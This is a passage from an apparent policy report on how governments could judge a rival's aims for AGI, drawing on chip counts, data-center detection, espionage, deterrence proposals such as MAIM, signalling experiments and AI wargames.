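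Washington distrusts Chinese AI companies because they may be unable to refuse their government, but it treated Anthropic as a risk after the company refused the American government. The dispute should make a Chinese analyst doubt that American laboratories simply carry out official policy. It should also make the analyst doubt that a laboratory's rules would restrain the American military for long, since the government can punish the company or use another supplier. The government's refusal to accept Anthropic's restrictions is some evidence that it wanted to keep the restricted uses of AI open, but it might also have refused because it did not want a contractor to set its policy.

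In 2020, Chinese regulators stopped the financial company Ant Group from selling shares to the public. Its founder, Jack Ma, disappeared from public view, and Kot notes that he resurfaced in 2025 at a meeting between Xi and business leaders. This shows that Beijing can stop a very large company from doing something profitable, but not that it can make a company do good research for a purpose its staff dislike, which is much harder.

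The state has also used small shareholdings to direct companies. A 1 percent stake in ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary let China's internet regulator name an official to its board, and he reportedly has a veto over some content on the video app Douyin. Because of such "golden shares", the size of a state investment is a poor measure of control. The national AI fund's 2 percent share of DeepSeek's funding round might give it no influence or a lot, depending on the terms.

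American disputes are also easier to see. Anthropic could sue, and its lawsuits made the disagreement public. A Chinese laboratory that disagreed with an official request might object quietly or not at all, so the lack of a public dispute is weak evidence that it agrees with Beijing. Neither the Anthropic dispute nor the Chinese cases show a government taking over a laboratory's AGI research, and foreign observers still have to guess how a government would try to do it.

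### Moonshot's removal of cyberattack material

A company can also try to show restraint on its own. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from its training data to limit misuse. This cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 percent to 81 percent, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model had scored 33 percent, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement.

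The sacrifice had some commercial cost, because the skills that help a model attack software also help it find flaws to repair. Z.ai, for example, advertises its own results on similar tests and sells cybersecurity work. But the cost to Moonshot was probably small. Fortune (2026) reports that it had annual recurring revenue of more than $200 million and a valuation of more than $20 billion. Losing 5 percent of that revenue would cost it about $10 million a year. Its users include the American companies Cursor and DoorDash, and a reputation for caution might help it keep such customers. In Quek's terms, Moonshot may have paid a reducible cost.

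Outsiders can check part of the claim because Moonshot published the model's weights in November, so anyone can test how well the model hacks. They can also retrain it, although teaching a model what it never learned is probably harder than undoing its training to refuse requests.

They cannot check what Moonshot kept. The 90.5 percent score presumably came from a version trained with the cyberattack material. If that version still exists, the company could give it to the Chinese military. Even a government seeking dominance would have no reason to object to the removal, because it would not want criminals to have a better hacking tool.

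The removal is therefore modest evidence that Moonshot worries about misuse or its reputation, and almost no evidence about Beijing's aims. Observers could infer more from the removal if they knew whether officials had requested it and whether the military had access to a version that still contained the material.

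## What chips, data centers and espionage reveal

Outsiders cannot tell whether Moonshot kept a version of its model that was better at hacking, but they can see much of the equipment that such a model requires. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips, a large building and as much electricity as a town uses. Observers have their best chance of inferring a rival's aims for AI by studying these physical resources.

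### What outsiders can count

Chips are the easiest part to count because so few companies make them. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory that goes with them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI attributed another 1.12 million, between 5 and 6 percent of the total, to China.

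These figures do not include a separate American total. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese laboratories and favors export controls, says that democracies hold a substantial lead in compute. The House Select Committee on China attributes China's weakness to its inability to make leading chips in the numbers and quality it wants, and says that China therefore depends on foreign cloud services.

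The figure for China probably understates what Chinese companies can use. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, lists smuggling and remote access to foreign hardware among the ways they make up for the shortage. China's Ministry of State Security set up a working group under its chief, Chen Yixin, partly to help companies get advanced chips and smuggle them in, according to Deccan Chronicle's *China's Spy Agency Made Advanced AI Chips Priority* (2026). On December 5, CIA director John Ratcliffe welcomed congressional scrutiny of Nvidia's security practices amid concerns that advanced American chips had reached China (The News International's *CIA chief John Ratcliffe backs Nvidia investigation, warning of China's AI ambitions* (2026)).

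The smuggling report makes Beijing's restrictions on H200 imports weaker evidence that China isn't sprinting to AGI. If Chinese spies were helping to smuggle in advanced chips, Beijing may have wanted the best chips for a few laboratories while reserving the ordinary market for Chinese chipmakers.

Other evidence can supplement the chip counts:

- Satellite images. Permits and company publications are not reliable enough on their own, and images provide an independent check, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. A 2025 report by two American organizations counted more than 250 high-performance data centers in China, as i-HLS's *China Accelerates AI Infrastructure Buildout* recounts. The count includes sites still in development.
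- Capital spending. The $100 billion a year intended for Stargate would be far too much for a side project. But an announcement is not a payment, and company accounts seldom separate chips for training from chips for serving customers.
- Released models. Anyone can test these. Anthropic says Chinese laboratories are close behind American ones on this measure, despite the gap in compute.
- Military procurement. DeepSeek has become part of the Chinese military's effort to modernize its health care, according to The Cipher Brief's *The AI race won't be won by the best model*. This is evidence of military use, but not of a weapon. The same article notes that the Pentagon added Alibaba and Baidu to its list of Chinese military companies in February. The listing records an American judgment, so an analyst should not count it as new evidence of what the companies do.

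### From a power supply to a training run

Suppose an analyst finds a site that draws 32 megawatts around the clock, about as much as 26,000 American homes. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, gives the figures for estimating what the site could do with Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Power for each chip | A server with eight H100s typically uses about 8 kW, or 1 kW per chip. Cooling adds about 60 percent | 1.6 kW |
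| Number of chips | 32,000 kW ÷ 1.6 kW | 20,000 |
| Top speed of the site | 20,000 × 989 trillion operations a second | About 2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second |
| Most it could do in two years | 2 × 10¹⁹ × 63 million seconds | About 1.25 × 10²⁷ operations |

Parshall estimates that a training run of 10²⁷ operations in two years would take about 20,000 H100s and 32 megawatts. Two of the proposed international agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would prohibit any larger run. Training GPT-4 took about 25,000 chips, according to CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, but they were older and slower than H100s.

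To finish the run in two years, the chips would have to work at 80 percent of their top speed. At 40 percent, which is closer to what large runs achieve, they would take four years. Less precise arithmetic, which an H100 does about twice as fast, could cut that to two. Parshall's range for cooling is 30 to 110 percent, so 32 megawatts could support about 15,000 to 25,000 H100s. With one of Nvidia's more efficient liquid-cooled systems, it could support the equivalent of about 34,000.

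The estimate also goes out of date quickly. The computation chips can do per watt grows about 1.6-fold each year, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025). Parshall estimates that algorithms are currently improving about threefold a year. If the owner installed new chips and used better algorithms after two years, the same 32 megawatts could support about 23 times as much useful training.

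### Three aims for the same building

The analyst now has a rough idea of what the site can do. At least three aims would fit it.

| Aim | What the chips would do | Evidence that might help to identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Selling AI services | Answer customers' requests | Contracts, prices and numbers of users |
| Training a frontier model | Work on one large run for months | The rhythm of power use, and a new model if the company releases it |
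| Military work | Train models for the armed forces or answer their requests | Procurement notices and unusual security |

Suppose the analyst starts with a 60 percent chance that the site is for selling services, 30 percent that it is for training a frontier model and 10 percent that it is for military work. Finding the site should hardly change these figures, because a site built for any of these purposes would be much the same. The earlier example of a data center that pays for itself has the same problem.

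The analyst could learn more from an electricity meter. Kimpson and colleagues, whom Parshall cites, found that training and ordinary use produce different rhythms of power consumption. Suppose the meter shows the training rhythm, which would have a 20 percent chance of appearing at a commercial site, 90 percent at a training site and 50 percent at a military one. The probability of a frontier training run then rises from 30 to 61 percent, but that of military work rises only from 10 to 11 percent.

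Foreign analysts would rarely have access to the meter. The method may also become less reliable because developers now train models partly by having them produce huge numbers of answers, which can look like ordinary use.

An analyst who knew that a data center was being used to train a frontier model would still not know what its owner or the owner's government intended to do with the model.

Physical evidence is better for ruling out what a rival can do soon. CSIS reports expert estimates that by 2030 a single leading model could require millions of chips. A country with 1.12 million chips in total could not train such a model now, whatever its leaders wanted, though they might intend to do it later.

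### What remains hidden

Satellite images do not show algorithms. DeepSeek built its R1 model, released in January 2025, at considerably lower cost and with much less infrastructure than American companies needed for their leading models, so an observer who judged DeepSeek by its chips would have underestimated it.

An observer who judges a company by its released models can make the opposite mistake and overestimate what the company can build. In distillation, a developer asks one model questions and trains another on the answers. The White House and American AI companies have accused Chinese companies of doing this covertly, according to Defense One (2026). A distilled model may perform well even if its maker could not have built anything as good on its own.

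The strongest models may also stay unreleased. Speakers on a panel covered by eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* thought American companies might be running research they would never disclose. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* describes a possible future in which China's counterpart to Anthropic's Mythos stays inside laboratories and ministries, and outsiders hear only rumors. Foreign analysts would then lose the evidence that released models provide, just when a model became most important.

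A large company can also hide a project among its ordinary work. If it owned 500,000 H100s, the 20,000 in the example would be only 4 percent of them.

Smaller sites are harder to recognize from outside, as Koopmanschap and Barten explain.

| Size in H100s | Outward signs | How easily satellites could identify it |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which are unusual for a building of about 2,000 square meters | Reliably, if nobody is hiding it |
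| 1,000 | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | With difficulty |
| 100 | A 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning | Hardly at all |

The 10,000-chip threshold, roughly 10 megawatts, rests on a single analysis by Joshua Clymer. His software found every data center in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. Intelligence agencies may do better with classified methods.

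The example site is well above the threshold, but its owner could divide the chips among four buildings of 8 megawatts each. Each building would train its own copy of the model and periodically exchange updates with the others. Parshall finds that this adds little to the total computing needed, unless there are many small sites with limited memory and slow connections. A government could also avoid the public power grid. Scher and Thiergart note that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can produce up to a few hundred megawatts of electricity.

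### Estimates of whether a covert project would be found

Most published estimates of detection assume an international agreement to limit AI. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed one between the United States and China called Plan A. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports the group's estimate that the two governments could use the records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC to track down 98.5 percent of existing chips. Rodriguez and Cox say in a summary of the plan that about 99 percent of the relevant compute is in large data centers that governments could declare to each other.

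| Source | Estimate | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Koopmanschap and Barten | Satellites can find most sites above 10,000 H100s, but nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 | Publicly known methods |
| Parshall | In many scenarios, about 30,000 inspections a year would give a 95 percent chance of finding part of a hidden network | Access to data from the American power grid, no off-grid power, and separate checks on declared sites |
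| Astral Codex Ten | Governments could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips | Both governments cooperate and order companies to open their records |

Tracking down 98.5 percent of chips does not mean having a 98.5 percent chance of finding a secret project. If 1.5 percent of today's 20.2 million chips were missing, that would be about 300,000 chips, enough for fifteen sites like the one in the example.

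Rodriguez and Cox argue that a covert project with smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open projects. This is plausible if compute determines the speed of progress, because the 300,000 missing chips would compete with almost 20 million others. But a breakthrough in algorithms could let a small cluster train a dangerous system, as *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* points out. *Additional research for Plan A* says that the project's members had different intuitions about covert projects and still have "substantial uncertainty".

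Spreading a project over many sites makes each site harder to find but gives inspectors more chances to find one. If the 20,000 chips were in four buildings, inspectors would need a 53 percent chance of detecting each building to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. If the chips were in 1,250 groups of 16, inspectors would need only a 0.24 percent chance of detecting each group. Both calculations assume that the chances are independent.

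Even the smallest group would use about as much electricity as 20 American households, day and night. Parshall says utilities have caught similar loads before. In British Columbia, the power company compared readings from different parts of its network to locate cannabis growers who were stealing electricity, and cut the theft by more than 80 percent.

These methods suit a government looking for lawbreakers on its own territory. A foreign intelligence service would not have the meter readings, and a government running a secret project could falsify them. Satellites don't require that government's cooperation, but they are least effective at finding small, dispersed sites.

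### Deterring what nobody can observe

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* that rival states could deter each other from seeking dominance through superintelligence. If one state made an aggressive attempt, the others would sabotage its project with cyberattacks or, if necessary, missiles. The paper calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

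MAIM depends on each side knowing when the other has begun such an attempt. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives four reasons to doubt that they would know:

- Chips and data centers are poor measures of progress, because new algorithms or more efficient learning could matter as much. DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior American officials of both parties.
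- Progress could come in jumps too sudden for a rival to detect and assess in time.
- The work is spread over many companies, some with several sites. At least a dozen American laboratories are developing frontier models.
- Spying on a rival's progress also helps a state copy its work, so the rival may see the spying as part of the race.

A government could therefore attack a harmless project or overlook a dangerous one. In an example from AI Frontiers, China stockpiles chips for a national cloud service, and the United States mistakes this for a rush to build superintelligence.

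False alarms could be common even with good intelligence. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 large AI projects are attempts at dominance, and that an intelligence service flags 90 percent of those and 10 percent of the rest. It would flag 45 dangerous projects and 95 harmless ones. About two-thirds of its alarms would be wrong, and few governments would want to launch missiles based on such unreliable warnings.

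Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang anticipated part of this objection. They wrote that states would have to "distinguish between destabilizing AI projects and acceptable use", and expected cyber espionage to be relatively easy. They also hoped that AI would eventually help verify what rivals were doing. AI Frontiers answers that such tools might not exist until after the dangerous period had begun.

The DeepSeek example is less damaging to MAIM than it seems. According to a Cipher Brief article that AI Frontiers quotes, the surprise over DeepSeek suggested that American intelligence had not looked much beyond initial research. Agencies can fix a lack of effort more easily than a basic limit on what they can observe. But if Graylin is right that Beijing did not know about DeepSeek's innovations either, American agencies would have had to spy on the company itself to learn of them.

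A government could instead try to stop its rival from carrying out any training run above a certain size, whatever the run was for. *Can the U.S. and China deny AI* models this approach. It uses public data to estimate where each country's compute is, then works out how long missile strikes could delay such a run. The attacker would have to know where the chips are but not what their owner intends. But it would be threatening commercial data centers only because of what they could do, much as Grey judged the German fleet by its capabilities.

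Imperfect observation can still deter governments. A government with an even chance of being caught should hold back if the punishment would hurt it more than success would help it. But the same uncertainty could lead a frightened rival to strike first. AI Frontiers' objections are therefore strongest against a policy of attacking when a rival seems close to superintelligence, because satellites can't measure how close it is. They are weaker against a policy of limiting very large concentrations of chips, because outsiders can find most of those.

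### Spying on companies

Spies and intercepted messages could reveal some of what satellites miss. On September 8, 2026, CIA deputy director Michael Ellis said that competition with China required different intelligence targets because much of the relevant information was in the private sector, MeriTalk reported. Global Times' *CIA seeks to use all aspects of spying against China* (2026) paraphrases him more bluntly, saying the CIA can treat information held by Chinese AI, chip and biotechnology companies as intelligence. The remarks raised tensions before a planned meeting of the two countries' leaders, according to CNA's *China slams 'bandit' CIA after economic espionage remarks* (2026).

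The practice Ellis described had begun years earlier. In December 2023 the New York Times reported, in an article reprinted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, that the United States had sharply increased its spying on Chinese companies and their technology. The CIA's spending on China had doubled since the start of the Biden administration. Still, Ellis said in July 2025 that the intelligence agencies had not monitored technological and economic targets well enough in the past (The Washington Times, 2025).

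A company's internal documents could reveal what images cannot. Its budget could show what share of its chips went to training, and its test results could show what an unreleased model can do. Messages between executives and officials might show whether the army had asked for the model. In Moonshot's case, one email could settle whether the version with the cyberattack material still exists.

Intercepted plans would be less useful for learning what a government will do with AGI. The government may not have a plan yet, and any plan it has could soon be out of date, as the September Programme of 1914 was.

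Espionage can also make the spying country look more threatening. In Axios' *Tech race with China is top intel priority, deputy CIA director says* (2025), Ellis, the deputy director, said the CIA wanted to help American companies keep "a decisive technological advantage". A Chinese official who caught an American spy in a laboratory could reasonably conclude that the spy was there to help the United States win.

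Outsiders cannot easily judge how well any of this works. Global Times repeats a claim by China's Ministry of State Security that the CIA's networks in China have suffered a "fatal blow". The ministry would like potential informants to believe this, so its claim is weak evidence of the CIA's access.

Chinese spies may have an easier task. In testimony published by the Hudson Institute, Feith says that private companies now hold an extraordinary share of strategically important technology, and that Chinese intelligence has every reason to target them. H.R. McMaster, a former national security adviser, told Defense One that American counterintelligence had lagged far behind the threat. The Washington Times (2025) reported a stronger claim from the company Gladstone AI, which said that the Chinese Communist Party had "almost certainly" penetrated all the frontier laboratories.

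Gladstone based this claim partly on interviews with laboratory staff and intelligence officers, but it does not establish what any spies learned. If the claim is true, Beijing may know more about American companies' work than Washington knows about Chinese companies'. But Beijing could still misjudge the American government, whose plans are not in the laboratories' files.

### Counting chips and counting ships

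Before the First World War, Britain knew roughly how many battleships Germany had, where they were and what they were for. Counting chips is less informative in all three respects. Epoch AI has located only about 15 percent of the world's advanced AI chips, though it looked only for large sites. A company can use a chip in another country over the internet, and the same chip can run a chatbot or support a weapons program. Better algorithms may also make a chip three times as effective every year, which did not happen to battleships in harbor.

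Chips are easier to track in one respect, however. American companies design many of the most advanced ones and TSMC makes most of them, so Washington can learn a great deal from sales records. The British navy had no comparable access to German shipyards' order books.

That advantage may not last. American export controls may slow China's AI program now, but they have also given China a strong reason to make its own chips. The United States will not have sales records for those chips, so the program may become harder to measure.

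## What experiments, games and expert surveys add

Sales records and satellite images can show where a rival's chips are, but people still have to judge what the chips reveal about the rival's intentions. Historians have trouble isolating what shaped such judgments because several clues have usually arrived together. In October 1962, for example, Nikita Khrushchev received three alarming reports just before he proposed a peaceful end to the Cuban missile crisis. Quek recounts that American forces had gone on high alert, a journalist had let slip to Soviet agents that Washington was close to intervening in Cuba, and American hospitals had orders to prepare for casualties. Nobody can say how much each report influenced Khrushchev. An experimenter can estimate the effect of each clue by giving different people different clues and comparing their answers.

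### Quek's experiments on threats

In December 2017 Quek recruited 1,707 American adults through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They all read that Country X and Country Z disputed a piece of territory and that X threatened war unless Z withdrew. Quek randomly assigned each person to read about one of the four kinds of costly signal, with a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a scale from "costless" to "extremely costly". In the reducible version, for instance, X had already paid the cost and would get all of it back by carrying out the threat. Participants rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 to 6.

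| Kind of cost | Rating at a cost of 0 | At 2 | At 10 | Change from 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 | +0.85 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 | +0.46 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 | +0.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 | +1.84 |

The published p-values imply that individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 2 points. Reducible costs therefore changed the average rating by almost one standard deviation, and sunk costs by a little under half of one. The other two effects were about half the size of the sunk-cost effect or smaller. The installment result may be due to chance, since a difference that large would appear about 15 percent of the time even if installment costs had no effect.

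A small cost made a threat more believable only when the cost was reducible. With the other three kinds of cost, people found a threat with a cost of 2 no more believable than one with no cost. Participants knew the scale went up to 10, so they may have taken a small payment as a sign of weak resolve. If people judge reassuring gestures in the same way, the inexpensive incident channel between Washington and Beijing may not reassure anyone.

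The four kinds should be ranked with caution, because the ratings in the table differ even when the cost is 0. All four descriptions then mean the same thing, since X loses nothing whatever it does, yet the average ratings range from 3.11 to 4.45. That gap is about five times its likely sampling error and larger than the effect of the highest cost in three of the four experiments. Mentioning a penalty for backing down, even a penalty of zero, seems to have made the threat more believable. Much of the large effect of reducible costs also comes from their low starting point, since at a cost of 10 their average rating was barely higher than that of tied hands.

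Quek concludes that people discount installment costs because the sender bears them later. This would matter for AI, since accounting for how chips are used would cost money every year. But the estimated effects of installment costs and tied hands differ by only 0.11 points, and the groups were too small to show whether that difference is real.

In 2016 Quek had also run signalling games in which participants' earnings depended on their decisions. Senders randomly assigned high resolve were more likely to pay a sunk cost, as theory predicts. But receivers were equally likely to give way whether or not the sender had paid, although in theory the signal should have let them tell resolved senders from bluffers. The Bayes' rule calculations in earlier sections describe what an ideal observer would learn from a rival's conduct, and Quek's receivers seem to have learned less.

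### Politicians as participants

Experiments on online volunteers may not show how policymakers read signals. For *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon ran a survey experiment with both members of the Israeli parliament, the Knesset, and the public. In both groups, sunk costs and tied hands affected how resolved a country seemed. Quek takes this as a sign that elites may read costly signals much as other people do.

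That is some reassurance about using ordinary participants, though Israeli politicians may differ from officials in Washington or Beijing. Yarhi-Milo and colleagues also note that signalling theories tend to assume a homogeneous audience, but Carter's advisers differed among themselves. Quek's design deliberately removed such differences by using unnamed countries without a history. This isolates the effect of the signal but leaves out the prior beliefs that divided Brzezinski from Vance.

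A larger gap is that these experiments measure resolve, meaning whether a country will do what it threatens. A government watching a rival's AI program wants to know whether the rival has peaceful aims, and a peaceful country can be very resolved. Quek mentions an inverse form of reducible costs, which would make a threat more costly to carry out and so less believable, but did not test it. A government would need this form to reassure its rivals. Yoder and Haynes's laboratory test of Kydd's model is more relevant, because its players had to decide whether to trust each other.

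### A game in which players learn the rival's plan

Games allow less of this control, but they are arguably more realistic than surveys because players face consequences for what they do, as War on the Rocks points out.

The RAND Corporation, an American research organization, runs a series of exercises called Day After AGI, in which players act as members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the president. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of one scenario, Two Moonshots. The scenario begins with intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company says it has crossed a threshold that amounts to AGI and asks the government for support.

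The scenario gave players an apparently direct report of a rival's decision, which Rosato thinks governments almost never have. The players still disagreed about what to do. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even if it meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Those who worried more about the dangers of AGI itself were willing to give up some of America's lead for an understanding with China. The players also had to judge whether the claims about AI's abilities were true, including the one implied by China's 12-month deadline.

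The Stag Hunt from the beginning of the report helps explain the split. Suppose two officials both put the chance that China will race at 40 percent. If the first assigns a value of 0 to coming second, the threshold for racing is 50 percent, so that official recommends restraint. If the second assigns it a value of −3, the threshold is 20 percent, so that official recommends racing. Better intelligence about China would settle their argument only if it moved the estimate below 20 percent or above 50 percent.

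But the scenario's reports showed players only that Beijing wanted AGI within a year, not what it would do with AGI afterward. Real evidence would probably be less clear as well. It is easier to judge intentions from a report that the Party has approved a moonshot than from import figures, a five-year plan and a founder's leaked remarks.

Six runs are also too few to show how often officials would choose a given response. Even if all six had ended with the same recommendation, the share of similar runs ending that way could plausibly be as low as 61 percent, since six matching runs would then still occur about 5 percent of the time (0.61 to the sixth power). All six used the same scenario, so they cannot show whether players would have reasoned differently about a Chinese missile program. Such limits are common. War on the Rocks contributors reported that most of the self-described analytic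 wargames they reviewed lacked adequate baselines for comparison. RAND's Girven claims only that the exercises add evidence on "how human reasoning operates under extreme technological uncertainty".

### Intelligence Rising

A longer-running game, Intelligence Rising, includes companies as well as governments. It typically has four teams, which may represent the United States, China and companies such as Google or Baidu, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games held between September 2020 and July 2024. An expert in eliciting judgments questioned the three senior facilitators about what they had seen.

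They reported these patterns, among others:

- Companies usually sided with their own government, so the players split into an American and a Chinese bloc.
- Companies told governments that they cared about safety but often gave it low priority internally.
- Teams found it hard to cooperate, and usually did so only when a government stepped in, for instance by nationalizing companies or forming partnerships with them. Even when teams had agreed to slow down and concentrate on safety, they struggled to trust one another and deception was common.
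- Stealing models or algorithmic secrets was among the most common moves in all the games.
- The side that was losing a race often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its most powerful AI.

Players did not have to work out whether their rivals wanted advanced AI, because every team in this game wants it. The frequent races are therefore partly a product of the rules and cannot show that governments would race. Players did have to guess at other things, such as how far a rival had got and whether it was keeping its promises. Deception may also have had fewer consequences than it would in real diplomacy. The 43 games took almost 200 hours in total, an average of less than five hours each, so a team that broke an agreement did not have to deal with the teams it had deceived for long.

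In the game, American companies and leaders often clashed over AI in autonomous weapons and then made a deal over policy or resources. A later dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon began partly over the same subject but went to court. By this rough comparison, the game included a real source of conflict but made it too easy to settle.

The facilitators also thought China was generally more consistent than the United States in trying to reduce risk, partly because American elections disrupted long-term strategy. This is weak evidence about Beijing. Gruetzemacher and colleagues observe that even Americans had trouble switching from playing a president of one party to playing a president of the other, and people who find that difficult are unlikely to predict reliably what a Politburo member would do.

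Running the games made the facilitators more worried that fear of AI could lead to war, but also more willing to accept China winning the race, provided that an agreement protected the independence of Western states. If they are right, what a rival plans to do after winning matters more than whether it is racing. Three people's impressions cannot establish that, but it is consistent with the models of technology races, in which the danger depends on how much a state would lose if its rival won.

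### What surveys measure

Surveys that ask Americans or Chinese directly what the other country wants from AI are hard to find. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) comes fairly close. It surveyed 1,000 people in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Taiwan, about their support for military AI and their trust in Russia, the United States and China. The researchers expected trust in a great power to matter most in countries whose immediate security environment includes that power, as Taiwan's includes China.

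A survey like this can show whether Americans who distrust China are more supportive of military AI, which is useful to know because public suspicion could push a government toward a race. But distrust is a poor measure of what people believe about China's aims. One American might distrust China because Beijing seems determined to reach AGI first, another because Chinese companies copy American models, and a third for reasons unrelated to AI. The correlation could also arise because people who favor a strong military tend to be suspicious of foreigners already.

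A national survey of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, but it measures only what people believe. If 70 percent of Americans thought China was racing to AGI, analysts would learn about the political pressure on Washington but nothing about Beijing's plans.

A better survey would ask specialists in each country how likely the other would be to race to AGI if their own country held back, since much of the case for restraint depends on that probability. It could also ask Chinese specialists what Beijing wants and ask American specialists to predict their answers, then do the reverse. The errors would show how well each group understands the other. But specialists in either country may not know their government's plans, and Chinese specialists may not feel free to say what they think.

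### The missing experiment

None of these studies tests whether people read a rival's AI program differently from one involving territory or weapons. Quek's 2017 scenario was always about territory, and neither AI game had a matching version about land or missiles. If players misread a rival's AI program, researchers could not tell whether they would have misread a rival just as often on another subject.

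Quek's method would need only modest changes to test this. Quek's instructions to participants began with a reminder that other countries' true intentions are sometimes difficult to know. A new experiment could keep that reminder and the unnamed countries, but vary what Country X is doing.

| Subject | What Country X builds up | How it shows restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Territory | Troops near a disputed region | It withdraws some of them |
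| Weapons | Long-range missiles | It dismantles some of them |
| AI | Data centers for advanced AI | It stops work on its most capable model |

For each subject, half the participants would read only about the buildup and half would also read about the restraint, at the same stated cost. Everyone would then rate how likely X is to want control over other countries, how confident they are in that answer, and how likely X is to have the same aim in three years. Lower confidence for AI than for territory would suggest that people find AI aims more opaque, and lower ratings on the last question would suggest that they find them more fluid. If restraint changed the first answer less for AI than for territory, people would be treating conduct in AI as a poorer guide to aims.

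Such a study would need more people than Quek's, which had about 140 in each group. If answers varied as much as they did in 2017, groups of that size would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between AI and territory only if restraint worked about 0.9 points better for one than for the other. To detect a half-point difference, each of the six groups would need about 500 people, or 3,000 in all.

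Two additions would help explain any difference. First, the experimenters could tell some participants that success would be worth the same to X in every scenario. If AI then alarmed people no more than missiles did, the original difference probably came from participants' beliefs about how much X would gain. Second, the experimenters could vary whether a government or a profitable company ran the program, and include a rocket maker that sells satellite launches. If people had as much trouble judging the rocket maker's intentions as the AI company's, the difficulty would come from mixing civilian and military business and would not be specific to AI.

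This design would still measure only what people believe. To measure accuracy, the experimenters would have to know the right answer, as Quek did in 2016 by assigning resolve to the senders. They could assign each sender to seek security or dominance, using payoffs like Kydd's, and pay observers for guessing correctly. They would tell some observers that the game was about territory and others that it was about AI, but keep the rules identical. The senders' aims could also change between rounds with a probability that everyone knew, so the experimenters could calculate how far an observer's confidence should fall after a round without new evidence. If confidence fell further in the AI version than in the territorial one, observers would be reacting to the word "AI", since the odds would be the same in both.

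Quek collected the 2017 answers in two days, so an online version of the first design could be run quickly. It should include participants in China as well as the United States, because American answers alone cannot show how Chinese observers interpret an American data center.
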